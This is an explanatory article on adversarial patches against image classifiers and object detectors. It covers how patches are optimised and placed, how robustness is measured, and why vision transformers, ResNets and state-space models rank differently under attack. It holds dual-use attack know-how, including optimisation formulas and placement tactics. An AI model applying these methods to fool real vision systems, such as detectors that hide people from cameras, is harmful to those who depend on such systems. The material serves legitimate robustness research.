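# How architecture and training affect robustness to adversarial patches

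## What is an adversarial patch, and how is robustness to one measured?

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of a photograph, usually in plain sight, whose pixels an attacker sets to whatever values make an image classifier or object detector err. The rest of the photograph stays unchanged. In the physical version, the patch is a printed sticker that the attacker places in the camera's field of view. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, most often the thousand object classes of ImageNet, the standard research collection of photographs. An object detector is a network that outputs several labels, each with a box around the object.

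Adversarial patches are a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a network gets it wrong. Most early research on adversarial examples dealt with faint noise over the whole image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the usual form of this threat, in which the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. This is a bound in the l-infinity norm, which is the size of the largest single change. Experiments on ImageNet often set ε to 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step scale of each colour channel, which a viewer will rarely notice.

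A patch attacker faces the opposite constraint. Typically 95% or more of the image is off limits, but the attacker can change the pixels in the remaining region to any valid colour. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) describes its patch attack in the terms used for bounded noise, but its bound of 255/255 allows any pixel value.

### How an attacker makes a patch

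Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN* (short for Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise), wrote the attacked image as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, m is a mask of the same size with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, δ holds the attacker's pixel values, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Outside the patch, the formula returns the original pixel. Inside, the first term is zero, so only δ remains. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on defences, explains that earlier attacks add noise to an image, while LaVAN replaces part of the image with noise. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) still base their test attacks on this formula in *Filtered-ViT*.

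Finding a good δ is like training a network, except that the attacker adjusts the patch's pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The attacker starts with noise or a blank square, pastes it into the image, runs the image through the network and computes a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each patch pixel would affect the output scores. The attacker then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, clips any value outside the valid range, and repeats the process. In each step, Karmon and colleagues raised the score of the desired class and lowered the score of the currently winning class. They stopped when the desired class reached 90% probability, or after 10,000 rounds.

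A patch made like this, for one photograph and one position, is fragile. When Karmon and colleagues shifted theirs by a single pixel, the network went back to the original class with high confidence. The cure came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who optimised the average result over many random distortions of the input and drew new distortions at every gradient step. They named the method Expectation Over Transformation. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, adapted it to patches:

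p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p, rotated and scaled by t, placed at location l. ŷ is the class the attacker wants, and E is the average over training images, locations and transformations. The attacker approximates this average by repeatedly sampling an image, a location, a rotation and a scale, and taking a gradient step each time. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten public patches for testing other people's models. Each was made using only 20 training photographs, with 5,000 passes over them, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels.

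The generality has a price, though. Athalye and colleagues observed that the wider the range of distortions, the larger the perturbation has to be.

### Two early patches

The 2022 survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* credits Brown and colleagues with the first patch made by training. Brown and colleagues cite earlier printed attacks, including eyeglass frames fitted to one person's face and stickers for stop signs, but their own patch was meant for any scene. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier labels a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker next to the banana, the label changes to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Karmon and colleagues read the results as showing that a patch optimised with full access to the model had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of cases, while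 a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image.

LaVAN, a month later, used a small patch and attacked only digital images. The patch measured 42×42 pixels in a 299×299 image, about 2% of the area, and sat near a corner, away from the main object. A version designed to work on any photograph was tested on 100 new ones. The model never predicted the original class, and it predicted the attacker's chosen class in 89% of attempts. However, this patch used pixel values outside the range that an image file can hold, which Karmon and colleagues compare to shining a flashlight into someone's eye. The figures to compare with other patch attacks are those for valid colours, where the patch caused an error in 78.9% of attempts and produced the chosen class in 74.1%.

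Other researchers soon extended patch attacks beyond classification. *PatchCleanser* (2021) lists attacks on object detection, semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel) and network traffic analysis.

### How attacks differ

Robustness tests that use the same network and patch size can still differ greatly, depending on whether the patch is image-specific or universal. An image-specific patch only has to work on the photograph it was optimised on, while a universal patch has to work on photographs the attacker has never seen, which is difficult when the patch is small. Gu and colleagues ruled out universal patches for their comparison of architectures because universal patches covering 0.5% of the image rarely fool a network.

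Measured robustness also depends on whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds against VGG, an older convolutional network. The targeted attack succeeded on 72.7% of images and the untargeted attack on 87.8%, even though the targeted attack was allowed four times the patch area (40×40 pixels instead of 20×20) and five times as many tries.

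Those were query attacks, in which the attacker sends images to the model and sees its scores but not its gradients. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model under test, and it reached 98.3% in the untargeted setting just described. In a transfer attack, the attacker has neither gradients nor scores and computes the patch on a different model. Such patches often fail to transfer. Targeted universal patches that Croce and colleagues optimised on a ResNet succeeded on VGG at most 3.3% of the time, while their best query attacks exceeded 70%. The usual way to make transfer more likely is to optimise the patch on several models at once, as Pintor and colleagues did.

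A patch's success also depends on where it is placed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) tested one of the ready-made ImageNet-Patch patches at different positions without changing its pixels. On a standard ResNet-50, the patch caused misclassification of 32% of the originally correctly classified images at a preset position, 39% at random positions, and 46% when a second network guided it onto the object. The figure rose to 84% when the patch was tried across a dense grid of positions and an image counted as misclassified if any position worked. This last test represents an attacker with thousands of attempts per image. A harmless grey square would presumably also cause some errors under the same rule, but the paper doesn't include that control.

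Most published robustness figures come from digital tests, in which the experimenter inserts the patch directly into the image file. A printed patch must also work despite changes introduced by printing, lighting and the camera. Athalye and colleagues included such changes among their random distortions, and the classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, although the adversarial pattern covered the whole turtle and so was not a patch in the sense used here. Brown and colleagues tested their printed patch on a commercial phone app without access to its model. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

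Patch size can outweigh all of this. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports an attack on a ResNet that succeeded on 19.32% of images with an 8×8 patch and on 97.75% with a 32×32 patch. The share of images classified as the attacker's chosen class rose from 5.45% to 93.79%. Both figures were close to 100% for patches of 64×64 and larger. Comparing models requires an intermediate patch size, because a large enough patch defeats every model and a tiny one defeats hardly any. Many studies of transformers use 16×16 pixels because that is exactly the area of one token, one of the small squares into which these networks cut their input. Gu and colleagues used this size, as did Croce and Hein (2022) in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*.

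| Patch (pixels) | Image (pixels) | Share of area | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 224×224 | 0.51% | Gu and colleagues; Croce and Hein |
| 20×20 | 224×224 | 0.80% | Croce and colleagues, untargeted |
| 42×42 | 299×299 | 1.97% | Karmon and colleagues |
| 40×40 | 224×224 | 3.19% | Croce and colleagues, targeted |
| 50×50 | 224×224 | 4.98% | Pintor and colleagues; Kimhi and colleagues |

Patch sizes are worth recalculating when a paper gives only percentages. Kimhi and colleagues describe a 10×10 patch as barely 2% of the image, but it covers 0.2%. Some recent tests use several patches at once. Khanal and colleagues place up to four in the corners, each covering between 1% and 4% of the image.

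### What the numbers mean

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The fooling rate is the share of images the model originally classified correctly that it misclassifies under attack. The targeted success rate is the share of attacked images that the model assigns the attacker's chosen label.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 test images. With the patch in place, it misclassifies 480 of those 800, and it assigns 60 of the full 1,000 to the attacker's chosen class. The fooling rate is 480/800, or 60%. Robust accuracy is 320/1,000, or 32%, provided that the 200 images it originally misclassified stay wrong (a patch occasionally causes a correct classification by accident). Targeted success is 60/1,000, or 6%. The same attack on the same model can therefore look strong or weak, depending on which figure a paper reports.

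If we ignore such accidents, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy (the accuracy without any attack) times one minus the fooling rate. Robust accuracy and fooling rate can therefore rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model classifies 600 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the patch makes it misclassify half of those. Its fooling rate of 50% is better than the first model's 60%, but its robust accuracy of 30% is worse.

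Papers use the same metric names for different measures. "Success rate" means the fooling rate in Kimhi and colleagues' tables and in Croce and colleagues' untargeted tests, but targeted success over all test images in Pintor and colleagues' benchmark. Gu and colleagues use the term "fooling rate", but compute it only on images that both of the compared models classify correctly. This makes the comparison fair within the pair, but each model's figure depends partly on the other model, so it can't be directly compared with figures from other papers.

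Some of the damage comes simply from covering part of the image, which any patch does. Brown and colleagues used an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control, and it was far less effective than the optimised patch. Pintor and colleagues pasted in random patches and found that a model's accuracy under them was roughly a linear function of its clean accuracy. Sample size also limits comparisons between models. Croce and Hein test on 1,000 images, where a robust accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is more robust than another.

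A bigger worry is that the attack may be weak. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because an untried attack might succeed more often. Croce and Hein show how loose this limit can be. They optimised a 16×16 patch briefly at every position on a grid, then continued for another 480 steps at the most promising fifth of the positions. This reduced ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 1.2%, whereas an earlier study had reported 24%. The two studies used different subsets of test images, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Only a proof gives a lower limit. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no patch of a stated size can change the answer.

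Detectors need another measure, because a detector can miss objects, invent them or put the box in the wrong place. A predicted box counts as right if it has the correct label and overlaps a true box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. To compute average precision for one class, the experimenter goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident. At each newly found object, they note the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that were right. They add up these values and divide by the number of true objects, so every missed object counts as zero. Suppose a scene has four people and the detector outputs five boxes that are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and average precision is 2.75/4, or 0.69. If a patch on the first person's shirt removes the first box, the precisions are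 1 and 2/3, and average precision falls to 0.42. Benchmark tables report the mean over all classes, called mAP. Papers about hiding people from cameras often report instead the share of people who disappear from the output, which doesn't count false boxes elsewhere.

### The networks

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3×3 pixels, across the image. Each value in the first layer depends only on a tiny neighbourhood, so the network needs many stacked layers to combine information from distant parts of the image. ResNet, the classic design, has shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep stacks trainable. ResNet-50 has 50 layers. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a ResNet that its designers altered step by step to resemble a transformer, until it outperformed the one they were imitating. Its first layer applies its filters to non-overlapping regions,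 and many of its later filters treat each channel separately.

A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into separate squares, called tokens. With 16×16-pixel tokens, a 224×224 image yields 14×14 = 196 of them. The network then applies self-attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights computed afresh for each image. Any token can therefore influence any other from the first layer on. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT but is trained more efficiently. Swin restricts attention to local windows and shifts them from layer to layer, restoring some of the locality of convolution. XCiT replaces ordinary attention with a variant that mixes channels, and adds convolutional layers so that neighbouring tokens can exchange information.

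Most detectors put extra layers on top of a backbone, a pretrained feature extractor that is often one of the networks above. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO series predict boxes and labels for a whole grid of locations in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. DETR and its successors use a transformer with a fixed number of learned queries, each of which produces either one box or a "no object" label. This removes the step that the older families use to delete duplicate boxes.

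### Training paradigm and training recipe

The layout of a network is one thing and its training another, and training splits further. The paradigm is the kind of learning signal. The classic signal is human labels. In self-supervision the network learns from unlabelled images, for instance by producing matching outputs for two crops of the same photograph. A third kind learns to match images with their captions. Adversarial training uses attacked images, and Mądry and colleagues put it as a single problem:

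min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, which is high when the network with weights θ gives the wrong answer for image x with true label y. S is the set of changes the attacker can make. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. This is whole-image adversarial training if S contains all noise patterns below ε, and patch adversarial training if S contains the changes a patch can make.

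The recipe is everything one can vary within a paradigm: data augmentation (random crops, colour shifts, blended images), the optimiser, the number of epochs, regularisation and the amount of data. Differences in recipe can spoil a comparison between architectures. Gu and colleagues tabulated the settings behind four popular models and found that the original ViT had extra pretraining data but no strong augmentation, DeiT had strong augmentation but no extra data, and the classic ResNet had neither. They also found that two normalisation techniques in one of the convolutional models had a significant effect on robustness by themselves. Attacking a downloaded ResNet and a downloaded DeiT therefore tests all these differences as well as the architecture. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with exactly the settings of DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, transformers of similar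 size, and checked that accuracy on clean images was similar within each pair.

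## Are vision transformers easier to fool with a patch than convolutional networks?

Published answers to this question conflict. In 2021 and 2022, four research groups attacked both DeiT-S (also called DeiT-small) and ResNet-50, which are similar in accuracy and size (about 22 and 25 million weights). One group found the transformer far more robust, two found it far less robust, and one found that patches fooled both networks almost every time. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups trained the networks, what the attacker could put in the patch, where the patch went and how long the attacker worked on it.

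### One recipe for both networks

Gu and colleagues came closest to isolating the architecture, because they trained both networks with DeiT's recipe. They ran Karmon and colleagues' attack for up to 10,000 steps and placed each patch exactly over one of the transformer's 196 tokens. These were the fooling rates, in percent:

| Model | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
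| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 96.1 |

In tests by Gu and colleagues, a single patch covering about 0.5% of the image fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50. When the attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, it succeeded 24.9% of the time on DeiT-small and 7.4% on ResNet-50. Successful attacks also took fewer steps on the transformers, averaging 294 for DeiT-small and 455 for ResNet-50. In the smaller pair of models, the averages were 65 for the transformer and 342 for the convolutional network. A single larger patch also fooled the transformers more often, until it was big enough to fool every model every time.

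The order reversed when no attacker was involved. Gu and colleagues took 10,000 images that both networks classified correctly and damaged randomly chosen tokens with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as blur and fog, at the highest severity. Again the figures are fooling rates in percent:

| Model | 32 tokens | 96 tokens | 160 tokens | All 196 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 38.9 |
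| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 49.8 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |

With random damage to nearly half the image, DeiT-small made fewer than half as many errors as ResNet-50, but it was easier to fool with an adversarial patch, so a test with random damage is a poor guide to robustness under attack. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to self-attention, which can ignore a damaged token but which an attacker can also direct to the patch.

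This experiment favours an attack on the transformer because the patch exactly covers one token, which gives the attacker full control over one of the network's 196 inputs. A patch that straddles several tokens controls only part of each. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at random, ignoring the token grid, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. ResNet-50 has no such grid, so its fooling rate of 30.6% should hardly depend on alignment. If so, alignment accounts for a little under half of the gap between the two networks, and the transformer is still clearly easier to fool without it.

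### Texture patches give the opposite answer

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) attacked the same two architectures and got the opposite result. Under attack, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, although their clean accuracies were almost the same (76.8% and 76.9%).

Bai and colleagues first trained each network in its customary way for 100 epochs. DeiT-S got three strong augmentations, two of which blend or splice training images together, and ResNet-50 got none of the three. The researchers suspected that this difference caused the gap in robustness to patches, and ResNet-50 did catch up with DeiT-S when they gave it the same augmentations.

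That can't be the whole explanation, because it accounts for catching up but not for ResNet-50's 30-point win in the test with a shared recipe. The attacks also differed. Bai and colleagues used Texture Patch Attack, a black-box method that fills up to four patches with textures from a dictionary prepared in advance. The patches may cover up to 10% of the image, about twenty times the area of one token, but the attacker can't tune each pixel to the network's gradients. Such a patch hides part of the picture behind a distracting texture, which arguably makes it similar to natural corruption, where DeiT also did better.

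A third study, *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), helps to separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the attack. It used the official DeiT and ResNet models, so its DeiT-S also had the advantage of the stronger augmentations. Under a gradient-based attack, a single token-sized patch left DeiT-S with 6.25% robust accuracy, compared with 24.00% for ResNet-50. Two patches left 0.20% and 6.65%. In both studies each network was trained with roughly its usual recipe, but a different network was more robust under each attack.

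### When the order flips

Fu and colleagues designed the Patch-Fool attack for transformers. The attacker picks the token that receives the most attention from the other tokens in the fifth layer, then changes all of its pixels over 250 steps, with no limit on how much they can change. The objective combines the usual classification loss with a term that rewards attention to the patch. A ResNet has no attention to exploit, so they attacked it with the classification loss alone and chose the position where the gradients were largest on average.

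The classification loss alone produced the 6.25% for DeiT-S, without the attention term. The term matters more for the largest pair of networks. With one patch and the classification loss alone, DeiT-B kept 22.12% accuracy and ResNet-152 kept 22.64%, too small a difference to separate them on 2,500 test images. Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B to 18.95%. For this pair and one patch, Fu and colleagues' claim that DeiT is consistently less robust therefore depends on a term that works only against transformers. With two patches, DeiT-B was clearly less robust even without the term, keeping 1.32% accuracy compared with 7.41% for ResNet-152.

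The paper's more original contribution is to show when the ranking changes. Fu and colleagues limited how many pixels the attacker could alter and how many tokens those pixels could span. When the attacker could alter only 0.05% of the image's pixels, roughly a tenth of one token, DeiT-S was more robust, with 68.99% accuracy to ResNet-50's 57.01%. At 0.3%, a bit more than half a token, the two were close when all the pixels lay in one token (26.84% for DeiT-S and 30.69% for ResNet-50). When the attacker could scatter the same number of pixels over the whole image, DeiT-S kept 14.02% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 0.76%.

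With 0.5%, enough to fill almost exactly one token, the results were as follows (robust accuracy in percent):

| Tokens the pixels may lie in | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 7.89 | 6.29 | 3.61 | 1.72 | 1.44 | 2.08 | 3.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.00 | 13.66 | 6.93 | 3.21 | 1.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

ResNet-50 is more robust than the transformer when the altered pixels are packed together, but less robust when they are spread thinly. Only the packed pixels are an adversarial patch in the sense used here. Scattered pixels are closer to noise, and earlier studies had mostly found transformers to be more robust to noise.

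Which model was more robust also depended on how much the attacker could change each pixel. When Fu and colleagues let the attacker change the pixels of one token by at most 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.83% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.16%. At a limit of 128/255, ResNet-50 did better, with 24.64% against 14.50% for DeiT-S.

This last pattern doesn't fit Gu and colleagues' results. Their faint patch, with a bound of about 8/255, fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. Fu and colleagues tested the same two architectures with an 8/255 bound and found DeiT-tiny more robust, by 57.57% to 45.31%. Neither paper explains the conflict. The most likely causes are differences in training recipe and patch position. Only Gu and colleagues trained their ResNet the way they trained DeiT, and Fu and colleagues placed the patch where the ResNet was most sensitive. The evidence that concentrated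 changes hurt transformers more is stronger than the evidence for the exact perturbation strength at which the ranking of the two architectures reverses.

### Where the patch goes

The patch's position matters much more for a ResNet than for a DeiT. Gu and colleagues measured the fooling rate at each of the 196 token positions. On ResNet-18, it ranged from about 20% in the corners to 60% near the centre. On DeiT-tiny, it was mostly between 50% and 70%, including in the corners.

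Patches work best against a ResNet when placed in the centre of the image, and this doesn't seem to be because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle. Gu and colleagues repeated the ResNet attack on images whose main object sat in a corner, and patches in the centre still worked best. They also attacked DeiT on images with the object exactly in the middle, and patches in the centre worked no better than patches elsewhere. They suggest that central pixels affect more of a ResNet's neurons than pixels at the edge do, while a transformer treats all positions alike.

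So a comparison that fixes the patch in a corner overstates the ResNet's robustness. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) put a 16×16 patch in the top left corner of every image. ResNet-50 kept 49.0% robust accuracy, far more than any transformer they tested at the same image size. They acknowledge that a patch in the centre could have a larger effect on a convolutional network.

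Averaging over positions also overstates a ResNet's robustness, though by less. The 39.4% fooling rate for ResNet-18 in the first table is the mean of the 196 values on the position map. An attacker who can choose the position separately for each image will do better than the mean. Fu and colleagues' results show part of this effect. Moving the patch from a random token to the most sensitive one reduced robust accuracy from 31.57% to 24.00% for ResNet-50, but only from 7.41% to 6.25% for DeiT-S.

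### How hard the attacker tries

Position is half of the attacker's problem, and the other half is finding good pixel values. Lovisotto and colleagues kept the patch in its corner and changed only the method of optimisation, which makes their results a good record of how much the method matters. Robust accuracy is in percent, on 1,000 images of 224×224 pixels:

| Attack on the top left corner | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
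|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 85.0 | 69.4 | 82.0 |
| Random search without gradients | 70.8 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 57.3 |
| 250 gradient steps | 55.1 | 13.5 | 19.8 | 36.0 |
| 250 gradient steps with momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| The same plus a loss on the class token's attention | – | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |

Momentum is a standard technique in which each step follows a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. Adding it lowered DeiT-B's figure from 36.0% to 16.8%. DeiT-T (DeiT-tiny) looked more robust than ViT-B without momentum but less robust with it.

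Attacks tested under the same name can also differ in strength. Lovisotto and colleagues put Patch-Fool's loss into their own procedure, without Patch-Fool's optimiser or its method of choosing the patch position, and DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy. Fu and colleagues, who introduced Patch-Fool, had reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 18.95% with the complete attack.

Croce and Hein attacked the same architecture with a patch in the same corner and reduced the 13.1% at the bottom of the DeiT-B column to 0%. They used an optimiser that adjusts its own step size, and they replaced the usual loss with the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. The 13.1% had been the strongest evidence that a large transformer has some natural resistance to a small patch. In all, DeiT-B's apparent resistance fell from 57.3% to 0% with no change in the patch's size or position.

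Croce and Hein don't give a figure for ResNet-50 in that corner, so the 49.0% can only be compared with a 0% that came from a better attack. The ResNet responds less to patches at the edge, so a real gap may well remain there, but its size is unknown.

They did attack both architectures in their search over positions, which used the same optimiser. The search covered all 196 positions aligned with the token grid and 169 centred on the grid's crossing points, where the patch covers a quarter of each of four tokens. It took about 42,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 250 in Patch-Fool. Robust accuracy was 0.0% for DeiT-S, 1.2% for ResNet-50 and 4.1% for XCiT-S, the transformer with added convolutional layers.

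On 1,000 test images, these percentages correspond to 0, 12 and 41 images on which the attack failed. The advantage of XCiT-S is probably more than chance, but a patch covering half a percent of the image still fools it 96% of the time, which is too often for the network to be reliable. ResNet-50 led DeiT-S by only about one point, compared with 18 points in Fu and colleagues' test. Aligning the patch with the token grid also mattered less. Aligned patches produced much higher losses on DeiT-S than patches that straddled tokens, but both kinds fooled it on every image, and on XCiT-S the straddling patches worked slightly better.

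Bai and colleagues saw the same collapse with faint noise over the whole image. With a noise limit of 0.001, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. With the more usual limit of 4/255, both had 0%.

Two scores near zero don't show that the architectures are equally robust, because both models can fail almost every time even if one is easier to fool. Gu and colleagues counted the steps needed for a successful attack, and their results suggest that the transformer takes fewer. Croce and Hein also used public models trained with different recipes, so their ranking wouldn't isolate the effect of architecture even if the gaps were larger.

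Whether vision transformers are easier to fool than convolutional networks depends on the attacker. Neither DeiT nor ResNet offers protection against an attacker who can compute a new patch for every image and place it anywhere, so the choice between them makes practically no difference. When the attacker can't choose the patch's position, plain transformers with 16×16 tokens do look easier to fool. A claim that one architecture is more robust than another should therefore specify the patch's size and position, the loss, the number of steps and whether the attacker could see the gradients.

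### Not all transformers behave like DeiT

Other transformer designs are more robust than DeiT and the original ViT, which are the plainest. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Swin, which uses local attention windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, which puts convolutional layers before its attention blocks, fell between the two families. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into tokens like ViT but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention. Its base version had a fooling rate of 31.36%, almost the same as ResNet-50's 30.6%, which suggests that cutting an image into tokens does not by itself make a network vulnerable.

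More recent work supports this, and success rates can differ widely among transformers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested four transformers with patches from a method designed for convolutional networks. The success rate ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, and the paper suggests differences in pretraining as a possible reason. These were transfer tests, so they don't show how the models would rank against an attacker with full access.

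Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, did give the attacker full access, and they added a newer kind of network. A state-space model reads the tokens one after another and keeps a running summary, or state, of what it has read:

h_t = A·h_{t−1} + B·x_t

Here x_t is the current token, h_t is the updated state, and A and B determine how much the old state and the new token contribute to it. The network multiplies the state by a third array, C, to produce its output. Mamba, the best-known family of these models, computes B, C and a step size Δ from each input. VMamba adapts the design to images by scanning them horizontally and vertically.

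Du and colleagues applied Patch-Fool at random token positions, with the same number of steps and test images as Fu and colleagues. They didn't include a convolutional network, but the two papers are close enough to compare. For DeiT-S with one patch at a random position, they report 6.6% and 7.41%, and for DeiT-B 25.4% and 24.76%. The ResNet-50 row below therefore comes from Fu and colleagues, and the rest from Du and colleagues (robust accuracy in percent):

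| Model | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 12.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-S | 6.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 25.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 9.66 | 0.60 |
| Swin-T | 40.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| Swin-B | 43.7 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| VMamba-T | 50.7 | 24.8 | 11.5 |
| VMamba-B | 59.7 | 30.8 | 10.2 |

Swin does at least as well as ResNet-50, in line with the earlier finding, and VMamba does better still. But the order reversed again under random damage, with Swin doing far better than VMamba when Du and colleagues blanked out whole tokens instead of attacking them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) finds state-space models more robust than Swin, ViT and ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network) to standard adversarial noise, which covers the whole image rather than a patch.

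There is good reason to doubt that VMamba's lead would survive a stronger attack. Du and colleagues ran a whole-image attack repeatedly, each time blocking the gradients that flow through one of the model's parameters. Blocking a useful gradient should weaken the attack, but blocking the gradient through Δ strengthened it, lowering VMamba-B's robust accuracy from 33.8% to 23.2%. They interpret this as evidence that Δ defends the model. Another interpretation is that the gradient through Δ misleads the attacker, so the standard attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

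The patch test probably shares this weakness, because it also uses the model's gradients. It also places patches at random, which weakens the attack, since Du and colleagues found VMamba-T most vulnerable near the centre of the image. VMamba-B's 59.7% is therefore probably as loose an upper limit as ResNet-50's 31.57%.

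## How does a small patch take over the decision?

ResNets and vision transformers both reach a decision using weighted sums of features computed from different parts of the image. A ResNet's final sum gives every part the same fixed weight, so an attacker has to make the patch's features extreme. A transformer computes its weights separately for each image, so the attacker can also increase the patch's weight.

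### Reach and size in a convolutional network

For a 224×224 image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs a 7×7 grid of feature vectors. The network averages these 49 vectors (average pooling), and a final linear layer turns the average into one score per class. Because that layer is linear, scoring each location before averaging gives the same result. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores each location separately to check which class it favours.

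A location's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it. One 3×3 filter has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels, adding a second on top expands it to 5×5, and layers that skip pixels make it grow much faster. In ResNet-50 it reaches 483×483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image. A small patch therefore lies inside the receptive field of most locations, wherever the attacker puts it.

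Xiang and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with a patch covering 3% of the pixels. The share of locations that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network as a whole was wrong on 99.9% of the images. On ImageNette, a subset with ten classes, the share rose from 15.3% to 56.4%, and the network was wrong on 99.1% of the images even though nearly 44% of the locations still favoured the right class.

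A minority of locations can decide the answer because the network averages scores without limiting their size, and the patches produced extremely large scores for the wrong class at some locations. Suppose 40 of the 49 locations favour the right class by 5 points each and the other 9 favour a wrong class by 30 points each. The total is 40 × 5 − 9 × 30 = −70, so the wrong class wins with less than a fifth of the locations. If the network capped every lead at 10 points, the total would be 200 − 90 = 110, and the right class would win.

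A cap does little good if the patch can reach every location, but smaller receptive fields limit its reach. With receptive fields of 17×17 pixels and locations 8 pixels apart, a 32×32 patch touches at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 locations in each direction, or 36 out of several hundred. Some certified defences use both a cap and small receptive fields. However, receptive fields this small reduce a network's accuracy on ImageNet to about that of AlexNet (2012).

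Receptive fields also help explain why patches near the centre of the image fool ResNets most often. According to Xiang and colleagues, each location is most sensitive to the middle of its receptive field, and its sensitivity falls exponentially towards the edge. A patch in the corner is close to the middle of very few receptive fields. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved their patch from the corner to the centre, ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while DeiT-B's hardly changed (13.1% to 11.7%).

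### How one token can dominate attention

A vision transformer adds one more token to the 196 it cuts from the image. This is the class token, from which the network reads the label at the end. In every attention layer the network computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length d. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

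Z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_m exp(Z_im)

new content for token i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The weights for each token i add up to 1, so when one token's weight rises, the total weight on the others falls by the same amount. If all 197 scores are 0, every token gets a weight of 1/197, or 0.5%. If one token's score rises to 6 while the rest stay at 0, its weight becomes 403/(403 + 196), or 67%, because exp(6) is about 403. The other 196 tokens share the remaining 33%, about 0.17% each.

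When the token under the patch gets such a score from every query, two thirds of the new content of every token, including the class token, comes from the patch. The next layer then works with tokens that carry the patch's content. A real layer weakens this effect somewhat, because it adds the new content to each token's old content and runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel.

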